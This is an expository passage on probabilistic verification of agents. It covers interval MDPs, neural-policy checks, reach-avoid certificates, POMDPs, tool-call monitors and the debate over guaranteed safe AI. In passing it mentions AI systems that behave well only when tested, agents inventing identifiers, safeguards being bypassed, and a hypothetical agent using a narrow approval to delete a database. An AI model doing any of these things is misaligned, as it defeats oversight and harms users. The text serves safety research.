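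These bounds get worse when the system has less noise. Noise spreads the next state over a wide area, so two nearby starting points have almost the same distribution of next states. If the noise is small, the two distributions may hardly overlap. If the noise is normally distributed, halving its standard deviation doubles the constant in the bound, and the bound grows without limit as the noise disappears.

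A different kind of guarantee avoids this problem for systems in which differences between starting states fade over time. With the same cells, Lavaei and colleagues show that the temperatures in the room and in the finite model stay within half a degree of each other for all 100 steps with probability at least 0.98. An analyst can therefore check a stricter range of 19.5 to 20.5 degrees in the finite model and subtract 0.02 from the resulting probability. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) also uses a safety margin. If a run from the centre of a cell meets its constraints by a large enough margin, runs from anywhere else in the cell meet them too.

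Cells can also vary in size. The density may change quickly in one part of the region and slowly in another, so FAUST² can start with large cells and split only those that contribute most to the error. This produces smaller models, although finding the right cells usually takes longer.

None of this helps with an unlimited horizon, because the error bound grows with N. Lavaei and colleagues cite a theorem that settles one case without a grid. If a closed and bounded safe region contains no set in which the agent can remain with certainty, the probability of staying in the region forever is zero. Normally distributed noise can change a temperature by any amount, so both the single room and the two-room building eventually leave their temperature range with probability one. A graph search can find the sets in which an agent can remain in a finite MDP, but the survey lists finding them in continuous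 systems as an open problem.

### Carrying the error as a range

A program can record the lowest and highest transition probability from any point in a cell, instead of choosing one point to represent the cell. This produces an interval MDP. In the room whose temperature changes at each step with a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees, the probability of exceeding 21 degrees in the next step is 0.048 from 20 degrees and 0.202 from 20.5 degrees. A cell from 20 to 20.5 degrees therefore has the range 0.048 to 0.202 for this transition. For a smaller cell, from 20 to 20.05 degrees, the range is only 0.048 to 0.057.

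Value iteration needs one extra step to work with ranges. Suppose three transitions lead out of a cell:

| Next cell | Probability range | Failure probability from there |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Failure | 0.05 to 0.15 | 1 |

The lower ends add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute. For an upper bound on failure, the algorithm gives as much as possible to the worst cell, then to the next worst. Failure gets 0.15, the middle cell 0.35 and the goal 0.5, so the failure probability is 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.22. For a lower bound, the algorithm starts with the best cell. The goal gets 0.7, the middle cell 0.25 and failure 0.05, so the failure probability is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.10. The true value lies between 0.10 and 0.22 wherever in the cell the agent is. If the agent has a choice of actions, the algorithm can choose the one with the best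 guaranteed value.

Interval MDPs also give valid bounds without a deadline, because the ranges contain the true probabilities at every step, but the bounds may be too wide to be useful. If an agent stays in a cell until it fails, and its chance of failing is between 0.01 and 0.02 per step, it fails within ten steps with a probability between 0.096 and 0.183. If the per-step range is 0 to 0.02 instead, the bounds on the probability of eventual failure are 0 and 1.

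Finding the ranges requires solving an optimization problem for every pair of cells. Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues, in *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, developed an efficient method for systems with linear dynamics. Much of the recent progress comes from using more hardware. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) describes a program that solves interval MDPs two to four times as fast as earlier tools on an ordinary processor, and faster by several orders of magnitude on a graphics processor if the model is large. Wooding and Lavaei (2024), in *IMPaCT*, spread the construction of the model over many processors and report a case study with 14 dimensions. Fine grids are still impractical in 14 dimensions, because two cells per dimension already make 16,384 cells and ten per dimension would make 10¹⁴.

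Ranges are also useful when the continuous quantity is time. Models of machines often contain timers, which track things like how long until a part breaks or a repair crew arrives. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri, 2026) divides the possible values of each timer into intervals. The interval is chosen at random, but the exact value within it is left unspecified, so the result is an ordinary MDP whose maximum and minimum probabilities bound the true ones.

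For example, suppose the breakdown and the repair crew's arrival each happen within five hours, with all times equally likely. By symmetry, the crew arrives first with probability 0.5. If each timer's range is split into two intervals of 2.5 hours, the order is certain only when the two times fall into different intervals, so the bounds on this probability are 0.25 and 0.75. With ten intervals they are 0.45 and 0.55, and with a hundred, 0.495 and 0.505.

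### Neural policies, one region at a time

A neural policy adds another difficulty, because its action can change anywhere in the space. COOL-MC runs the network on every state, which is impossible here. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead bound the network's output over whole regions of states. Their policies choose actions at random. The network gives each action a score, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

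probability of action a = e^(score of a) / sum of e^(score) over all actions

The procedure starts from the region of possible initial states and continues as follows:

1. An optimization program finds the highest and lowest score of each action over the region. It can do this because each unit in the network either passes on its input or outputs zero, so a yes/no variable for each unit is enough to describe the network exactly.
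2. The scores give a range for each action's probability. If a range is wider than a chosen threshold, the program splits the region and tries again.
3. For each action, the program computes a region that contains every possible next state.
4. It repeats these steps for the new regions until it reaches the time limit, and an extension of PRISM then computes the highest failure probability in the resulting interval MDP.

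Bacci and Parker tested three small tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units each. In the first, the agent must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. In the second, it controls a car that must not run into the car ahead, and in the third it balances a pendulum. The physics is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The table shows some of the results. "Merging" means the program reuses an earlier region if a new one lies completely inside it.

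| Task | Steps | Shape of regions | Threshold | Merging | States in the interval MDP | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car | 7 | Rectangles | 0.33 | Yes | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 |
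| Car | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

These were typically the longest horizons the program could handle within three hours on a four-core computer. Building the interval MDP took most of the time.

The upper bounds on the car's crash probability range from 62% to 3.1%, although the task is the same in every row. The lowest bound shows that the agent crashes within seven steps with probability at most 3.1%, so nearly all of the 62% is overestimation by the method. The method gives no lower bound, so the true probability may be far below even 3.1%. For the ball, using octagons proves that the agent never fails within 20 steps, while using rectangles with merging shows only that the failure probability is at most 63%.

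Several approximations loosen the bounds. One is that the program bounds each action's score separately. Suppose two actions always have equal scores, which vary between 0 and 1 across a region. The policy chooses each action with probability 0.5 everywhere in the region, but the program has to allow for a score of 1 for one action and 0 for the other, so its range for each probability is 0.27 to 0.73.

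The shape of the regions matters too. The possible next states rarely form a rectangle, so a rectangle around them also includes states that the agent cannot reach. Each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set, so the excess can grow. A region counts as a failure if any part of it is unsafe, so an oversized region can make a safe agent appear dangerous. Bacci and Parker saw this with the ball, where large rectangles eventually overlapped the unsafe states. Merging makes the problem worse because it replaces a small region with a larger one. More flexible shapes did not always help. Regions designed to follow the car policy's decision boundaries gave a bound of 0.47 in a setting where octagons gave 0.078.

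The ranges for the actions also add up over time. With a threshold of 0.33 and seven steps, the general limit on accumulated error is 7 × 0.33, or about 2.3, which would rule out nothing. The actual bounds are much tighter because many of the uncertain choices don't affect safety, but a longer horizon allows more of the ones that do.

Bacci and Parker's method builds on *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which the policy is deterministic but its actions can fail. An ordinary MDP is enough in that case because the network's output doesn't have a range of probabilities.

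### A function that falls on average

A certificate can avoid building a finite model altogether. For continuous states it is a function V that gives every state a number, somewhat like a measure of danger. In one common form, the conditions for a reach-avoid certificate are:

- V(x) is at least 0 everywhere.
- V(x) is at most 1 in every state where the agent may start.
- V(x) is at least β in every forbidden state, for some β above 1.
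- In every other state outside the goal, the expected value of V after the next step is at least ε lower than V(x), for some fixed ε above 0.

If such a function exists, then with probability at least 1 − 1/β the agent reaches the goal without entering a forbidden state. V is also called a reach-avoid supermartingale, because a supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

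In the proof, each run stops when it reaches the goal or a forbidden state. The expected value of V starts at 1 or less and never rises. If the agent enters a forbidden state with probability q, the runs that do so contribute at least q · β to the expected value, so q · β ≤ 1 and q ≤ 1/β.

It remains to show that runs end with probability one. Each step lowers the expected value of V by at least ε times the probability that the run is still going. Since V cannot go below 0, the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε. If a run had a positive probability of continuing forever, that number would be infinite.

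An invented example shows how little calculation this can take. A drone is x metres from its landing mark and starts at most 1 metre away. At each step its controller halves the distance with probability 0.8, but a gust doubles it with probability 0.2. The goal is to get within 0.1 metres without ever being 10 metres away or more. Let V(x) = x. The expected distance after a step is

0.8 · x/2 + 0.2 · 2x = 0.8x

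so V falls by 0.2x on average, which is at least 0.02 outside the goal. In the forbidden states V is at least 10. The drone therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.9, after at most 50 steps on average.

The function V(x) = x^1.9 gives a better bound. Its expected next value is about 0.96 · V(x), and it is at least 79 in the forbidden states, which proves a success probability of at least 0.987. The exact probability from a distance of 1 metre is 256/257, or about 0.996. A weak certificate is therefore not evidence that an agent is dangerous. Certificates also have an advantage over gridding here, because the drone's next position has only two possible values and no density, so the error bound for cells does not apply.

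The strict decrease by ε serves the same purpose as the ranks in a certificate for a finite MDP. Without it, V(x) = x would satisfy all the conditions even for a drone that hovers forever instead of landing. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) uses the finite-horizon recursion to explain how proofs of safety and reachability differ. Proving that an agent is safe requires a function that is an upper bound on its probability of failure, while proving that it reaches a goal safely requires one that is a lower bound on its probability of success.

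Many systems have no function that falls everywhere, because noise disturbs them even in their safest states. A weaker condition is enough over a limited number of steps. If V rises by at most c per step on average, the same argument shows that the agent enters a forbidden state within N steps with probability at most (1 + c · N)/β. With c = 0.01 and β = 100, this bound is 2% over 100 steps and 11% over 1,000.

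### Finding the function

For simple dynamics, V can be a polynomial. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) gives conditions for limited horizons and uses semidefinite programming to find functions that satisfy them in two examples. Semidefinite programming extends linear programming and can search for polynomials that satisfy inequalities everywhere in a region.

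When the dynamics are complicated or the policy is a neural network, the certificate is often a neural network too. *VeRecycle* (2025), which deals with certificates for systems that later change, credits this approach to Žikelić, Chatterjee, Badings and their colleagues. A training program adjusts the network until the conditions hold at a set of sample states. A separate checker then tests whether they hold everywhere. If it finds a state where they fail, the program adds that state to the samples and continues training. Only the final check counts as proof, because a network can satisfy the conditions at every sample state and still violate them elsewhere.

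One way to check infinitely many states is to divide them into cells again. For the drone with V(x) = x, the value of V changes by at most 1 per metre and its expected next value by at most 0.8, so the expected decrease in V changes by at most 1.8 per metre. In a cell 0.022 metres wide, every point is within 0.011 metres of the centre, so the expected decrease there differs from that at the centre by less than 0.02. At the centre of the cell nearest the goal, the expected decrease is 0.0222, so V must decrease on average throughout that cell. The same test succeeds in every other cell, and 450 cells cover the distance from 0.1 to 10 metres.

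These cells do not introduce an error that accumulates over time, because the checker only needs a yes-or-no result for each one. The 450 cells are therefore enough for an unlimited horizon. But the number of cells grows with the number of dimensions, and a three-dimensional region with sides of the same length would need about 91 million cells of the same width.

The program can also train the policy together with the certificate, changing the agent's behaviour wherever V does not fall. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) identifies two limits of this approach. A certificate that does not depend on time may need a large network, and the methods for checking networks scale poorly and handle only simple ones. The paper proposes a certificate that changes over time instead. This suits a task with a deadline, because a position that is promising early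 on can be hopeless near the deadline.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies neural certificates to systems that move continuously in time instead of in steps. The expected fall in V then becomes a rate that depends on V's derivatives, but the guarantee is again 1 − 1/β. The paper covers both finding a certificate for an existing controller and training a controller and certificate together.

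### Cameras and world models

An agent with a camera has a much larger input. Even a greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels has 4,096 numbers, and dividing the range of each into only "dark" and "bright" would produce about 10^1,233 cells. A verifier would also need a model of which images the world can produce.

*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes perception by its error rates instead of using images. Its "world model" is a set of linked probabilistic models that engineers specify, with some of the probabilities estimated from data. In AI research, the term often means a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next.

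Their main example is a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility to put on a coat. Four models describe it:

- One gives the probability that the robot picks up the coat within 90 seconds.
- One describes the monitor that watches whether the person is all right. It combines a fast classifier with a slower, more accurate one.
- One decides how often to use each classifier.
- One describes the dressing itself, where the robot chooses between dressing slowly and dressing fast without knowing the person's true state.

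The coat model runs in continuous time. Suppose, using invented values, that the robot makes an attempt every 20 seconds on average, succeeds with probability 0.8, and tries again after half of its failures. Each attempt then has a 0.1 probability of ending the task in failure and a 0.1 probability of leading to another attempt. Without a time limit, the robot succeeds with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. Within 90 seconds, the probability is 0.87. The dressing model uses this result as the probability of its first transition.

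Some of the models depend on each other. The monitor's accuracy depends on how often it uses each classifier, which the controller decides based on the monitor's accuracy. Calinescu and colleagues therefore built a tool that works out which models it can solve in sequence and which it has to solve together. The tool can then look for a dressing policy with a low probability of failure.

The guarantee covers the camera only as far as the error rates describe it. A classifier's average accuracy may not apply to the room where the robot works, and its errors may not be independent. Suppose it misses a distressed person in 10% of images. If the errors were independent, it would miss the person in three images in a row with probability 0.001. If the errors occur because a sleeve covers the person's face, it may miss the person in all three images, and the probability could be as high as 0.1. The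 policy must also use only what the monitor reports. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) warns that the computed probability of reaching a goal may be too high if the analysis assumes the controller sees the true state.

A neural network that predicts the next state could replace a hand-written model, and the methods above would then give bounds for the network's model of the world. Applying these bounds to the real world also requires a limit on the network's prediction error. Because errors in transition probabilities can add up over time, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 over 100 steps requires a limit of 0.0001 per step in every state the agent might visit. A low average error on test data does not establish that limit, because the data may contain few of the states that come just before a failure.

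## What can a correct reachability result miss?

A model checker can compute a failure probability correctly, and a certificate can protect against bugs in its software, but the result still describes only the model. The real agent may fail more often because the model has the wrong probabilities or treats linked failures as independent. The agent may also lack information that the model assumes it has, or cause harm that the target set leaves out. Each problem has a partial remedy. How well these remedies can work is also central to a dispute about whether formal models could guarantee the safety of advanced AI.

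### The worst case over many models

If an analyst knows the transition probabilities only roughly, an interval MDP can give the result for the worst model within the possible ranges. Volk and colleagues do this for the full Orchard game by letting the probability of each die face vary between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best chance of winning is 0.63 with a fair die, 0.43 with the least favourable die in this range and 0.80 with the most favourable. An uncertainty of less than three percentage points per face affects the chance of winning much more than the player's strategy does.

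For the worst case, the Bellman equation has a minimum inside the maximum:

x(s) = max_a min_p Σ_s′ p(s′) · x(s′)

Here p stands for any probability distribution that the ranges allow for action a in state s. Value iteration can solve this equation because the worst case for each state and action doesn't depend on the probabilities elsewhere in the model. Researchers call this property rectangularity. For interval MDPs without a deadline, the solution is also the same whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed or change at every visit.

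Real uncertainty often lacks this property. Suppose a robot has to pass two doors, each controlled by a flip of the same biased coin. Heads opens the first door and tails opens the second, and the probability p of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot gets through both doors with probability p(1 − p), which is between 0.24 and 0.25. An interval MDP does not represent that both doors use the same coin, so it allows a probability of 0.4 for heads at the first door and 0.4 for tails at the second. Its bounds are 0.16 and 0.36, which are correct but much wider than necessary.

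A parametric model keeps the link by using the same symbol p in both places. The result is a formula instead of a number, and the formula can become enormous. Volk and colleagues report that it is already very large for the Orchard game, which has only 90 states. Storm can instead test directly whether a requirement holds for every value of p in a given region, but linked probabilities are still much harder to handle than separate ranges.

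Both methods also work only if the ranges contain the true values. If an analyst estimates many ranges from data, some will probably miss the true value. A transition that the modeller considered impossible has no range. The world can also change after the measurements, sometimes because of the agent itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions that once people are used to autonomous vehicles, they may drive more aggressively around them.

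A monitor can look for such changes by comparing what happens during operation with the model's predictions. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* includes this kind of monitoring in the plans of a British research programme on mathematical safety guarantees. Monitoring works best for common events. If the probability of failure per step doubles from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, it takes roughly a million steps to notice the change reliably, and by then the agent has failed about 20 times.

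### When two checks fail together

Suppose two detectors check an agent's outgoing messages for private data, and each misses 1% of the cases. If their errors are independent, both miss the same case with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If they always miss the same cases, the probability is 0.01, which is 100 times as high. The modeller has to choose which number to use, and the model checker will compute a result that is correct for the model either way.

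A modeller who knows why the detectors fail together can include the cause in the model's state. For example, both detectors might be unable to read scanned images, which make up 0.5% of cases, and might independently miss 0.5% of the other cases. Each still misses about 1% overall, but both miss the same case about 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often as they would if all their misses were independent.

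Often nobody knows the cause. Two simple limits still hold, however the events A and B are related:

Pr(A and B) ≤ min(Pr(A), Pr(B))

Pr(A or B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B)

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to whole sequences of actions. Its monitor intercepts each tool call before it runs and computes an upper bound on the probability that the call would violate a security rule. The monitor blocks the call if the bound is too high.

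In one of their examples, an agent removes private data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combined file to another company. File A contains private data with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. A leak happens if file B is private, or if file A is private and the redaction fails. With independent events, the probability is

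0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

Without the independence assumption, the redaction might fail only when file A is private, which gives a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.09. These failures might also happen only when file B is harmless, so that the two causes of a leak never overlap. The upper bound is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks any action with a risk of at least 30% would stop this one if it used the upper bound, but would let it through if it assumed independence.

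The difference can be much larger. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file, assuming the runs are independent reduces the calculated failure probability from 0.1 to 0.01. But a tool that missed a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true value may still be 0.1.

The exact upper bound comes from a linear program with one unknown for every combination of true and false facts, and thirty facts have about a billion combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which is 465 numbers for thirty facts, and use semidefinite programming to find the highest risk consistent with them. This ignores some restrictions on how three or more facts can combine, so the result may be higher than the exact bound but never lower.

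The tests covered 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 runs of agents with other tools, leaving out those too complex for the exact calculation. An action counted as unsafe if its exact worst-case probability was above the threshold. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that each method blocked in the shell tasks.

| Method | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
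| Upper bound from pairs of facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Independence, with a random value from each input range | 60.0% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| Independence, with the highest value from each input range | 95.8% | 83.0% | 93.9% |
| Separate yes-or-no decision for each fact | 71.6% | 70.2% | 93.9% |

The 100% in the top row follows from the mathematics, since a bound that is never too low can't miss an action whose exact risk is above the threshold. In the experiment, the bound was also tight enough to cause no unnecessary blocking in these tasks. It took 0.22 seconds on average, compared with about one second for Praline, an earlier program that also avoids the independence assumption, but it was slower than Praline on a set of harder problems about leaks in cryptographic software.

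The two rows for independence also show that most of the missed actions in the original comparison disappeared when the simulation used the highest value in each range, so the independence assumption did not cause them. The assumption accounts for the remaining 4 to 17 percentage points. Because the researchers generated the probabilities for these tasks at random, the results don't show how often real agents leak data.

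Assuming independence can also make the risk look too high. If two files each contain private data with probability 0.2, the combined file contains private data with probability 0.36 if the files are independent, but only 0.2 if they always contain the same data. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues assumed that all input files were positively correlated and set the threshold to 0.2, only 61% of the actions blocked under the independence assumption were unsafe. Their method can take this correlation into account, and 98% of the actions it blocked were unsafe.

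Without such knowledge, the upper bound grows quickly over long runs. If an agent combines 50 files, each private with probability 0.02, the bound reaches 1, although the probability that at least one is private would be 0.64 if the files were independent and could be as low as 0.02. Someone must also write a rule for what each tool does to private data, which is impossible in advance for agents that write and run their own scripts. The method also assumes that an attacker can't influence how often the tools fail. An attacker who learns which names the redaction tool misses could break this assumption.

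### An agent that cannot see the whole state

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. The policy can therefore use only the observations and actions so far. Several states can produce the same observation.

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to its goal and the other to a staircase it would fall down, and each door is equally likely to be the correct one. The robot can scan the doors as often as it likes, and each scan points to the correct door with probability 0.9, independently of the others. In the ordinary MDP, where the policy can depend on which door is correct, the maximum probability of reaching the goal is 1. A robot that uses only its latest scan achieves at most 0.9.

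The robot can do better by remembering its scans. What matters is its belief, meaning the probability of each state given everything it has observed. If scans in favour of the left door outnumber the others by k, the left door is correct with probability

9^k / (9^k + 1)

The robot's probability of success is 0.9 for a lead of one, 0.988 for two and 0.9986 for three. Waiting for a larger lead always raises this probability, which can come as close to 1 as we like but never reaches it, so no policy is best. In a finite MDP, by contrast, some deterministic memoryless policy always achieves the maximum.

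A POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, but there are usually infinitely many beliefs. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that for POMDPs without a time limit, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches the target with a probability above a given threshold. The problem is undecidable even if the agent observes nothing. With a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many histories, so a program can in principle try every policy. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps: with two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about a million histories after ten steps.

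Undecidability means that no method works for every POMDP, but many individual cases are solvable or at least allow useful bounds. Any policy gives a lower bound on the maximum probability. The ordinary MDP gives an upper bound because a policy that sees the full state can do at least as well as one that sees only part of it. Storm narrows the gap between the bounds by exploring part of the belief MDP.

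Volk and colleagues tried this on a version of Orchard in which the players can't see how much fruit is left on each tree. The model has 22,469 states but only 546 observations. The best chance of winning is still 0.631, because a player can count the fruit already picked. They then added a player who secretly steals fruit before the game starts, which makes the game easier but prevents the others from counting. This raised the best chance to 0.660, compared with 0.666 for players who can see everything. Storm's upper and lower bounds agreed to at least five decimal places in both games, although Storm took much longer on the second game than on the ordinary MDP.

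Checking one particular agent with a finite memory is decidable, because its induced Markov chain is finite. A language-model agent's memory includes its context, which is the text it has received and written so far. The number of possible contexts is finite but far too large for a model checker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^5,000 possible contexts of just 1,000 pieces.

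Practical models therefore leave out most of the context, as ProbGuard's do, so the current state may not be enough to predict what happens next. Suppose half of an agent's runs begin with a malicious instruction that the model's state does not record. These runs fail with probability 0.2 per step, and the others never fail. A Markov chain learned from many ten-step runs has a failure probability of about 0.06 per step. The chain predicts the failure rate within ten steps fairly well (0.47, compared with a true rate of 0.45), but for 100 steps it predicts almost certain failure, although only half of the runs ever fail.

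The error can also go the other way, if the agent becomes less reliable as its context grows. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* proposes that this might happen after a monitor blocks an action, because the context then contains a refusal, which may have been rare in the model's training. The agent may then make more mistakes, which lead to even less familiar situations, and the total number of mistakes could grow with the square of the number of steps. None of the studies in the survey tested this idea, but a chain whose state doesn't record earlier refusals could not represent the effect.

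### Harms that nobody labelled

A reachability query counts only the states in its target set. If the target set for a delivery robot contains only collisions, a robot that never collides but parks in front of a fire exit has a failure probability of zero. Adding "blocks an exit" to the labels would help only if the state also records where the exits are.

Combining all known harms into one target set can hide differences between them. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe, 2026) studies requirements that limit the probabilities of several failures jointly. In its example, one action leads to each of two failures with probability 0.005, and another leads to them with probabilities 0.009 and 0.001, so the total is 0.01 for both actions. But if the system runs twice independently with the same action, the probability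 that both runs end in the same failure is 0.000050 for the first action and 0.000082 for the second. The paper's method can prove such joint limits for every policy, but only for failures that someone has named.

The people who build a language-model agent or its monitor usually have to turn a general wish for safety into formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls this specification step the bottleneck, because writing formal rules takes experts and agents have too many uses for experts to cover. Language models can help with the translation, but their formulas can be grammatically correct and still mean the wrong thing. On one benchmark, GPT-4o wrote formally valid descriptions of planning problems in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These models are old, so current ones may do much better.

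A wrong formula is dangerous because the verifier may report no violation. For example, if the rule is "never delete a file without approval" but the model's state records only whether the user has approved a deletion, an agent can get approval to delete a temporary file and then delete a database. The probability of reaching a violation is zero because the run contains an approval. Some translation tools ask the user about ambiguous requirements, which reduces such errors but does not eliminate them.

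The survey's comparison of seven verification and enforcement systems shows a similar gap. Most check the order of actions or the use of tools, but none fully checks whether the identifiers an agent supplies are genuine, and only one does so partially. Yet inventing identifiers was one of the unsafe routes that agents tried in the study of customer transactions.

One remedy is to list permitted states instead of harmful ones. Every other state then belongs to the target set, so omitting a state from the list causes a false alarm instead of a missed failure. This works for an agent with a narrow task, but it would rule out much of what a general assistant does. It also can't detect a harm that the model's states don't represent.

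Other harms are hard to define at all. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may match people's judgement in ordinary use but stop matching it once an agent tries to keep the number low. Even a clear definition of harm doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set these limits, ideally through collective deliberation, and Ammann's programme includes research on how to combine the preferences of the people affected.

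### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed basing the safety of powerful AI systems on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example as a PCTL formula or as limits on reachability probabilities. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

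They mainly argue that tests can't give enough confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. An advanced system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it, and over long periods the world may change from the test conditions. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

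In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather study the threats directly. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson also doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, and argues that engineers have understood its practical limits for decades.

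Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound shrinks over long horizons, as an agent's chance of survival does. The model can also leave the choices of hard-to-predict people open, so that the proof has to hold whatever they do. But calculating the bound requires a value for ε, and finding one is the problem Hatfield-Dodds describes. If the model allows people every possible behaviour, there may be no useful agent that is provably safe.

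Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system would be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require accurate predictions of the world. They conclude that if such predictions are possible, so is a good world model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a plan needs accurate predictions only for the events it depends on, while a proof of safety has to cover everything the system might do. The predictions might also exist only inside a neural network that nobody can inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and understandable.

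Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so an engineer can question a particular transition probability or a missing state. This is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't show that any model will be accurate enough for a guarantee.

Some defenders would avoid the hardest cases by designing systems to be easy to verify. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of them compares this with ordinary software, where nobody has to verify every possible program. Another participant also favours software that carries its own proofs, but finds the proposals under discussion "wildly unrealistic". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't produce certain pathogens. A list of known pathogens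 is much easier to specify than "no dangerous molecule". They note that even a perfect model of physics would not determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans without detailed facts about human cells.

The same defender expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. AI has since gone further, as the new algorithm for linear programming shows. This makes the verifier less of an obstacle, but better proofs don't improve the world model or specification. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research goal, but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

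The largest practical test of these ideas is a programme that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, started in 2024 and Ammann now directs. One aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director, cancelled a planned phase to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general models were likely to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. By May 2026 the programme had moved the £18 million for that work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and made cybersecurity the first application.

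These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and international politics, so the change does not settle whether adequate world models are possible. But cybersecurity is a good place to start, because a program's code is already an exact description of much of what the proof has to cover. Formally verified software from an earlier American project withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. Even in cybersecurity, the model can leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the proofs about the software did not cover.
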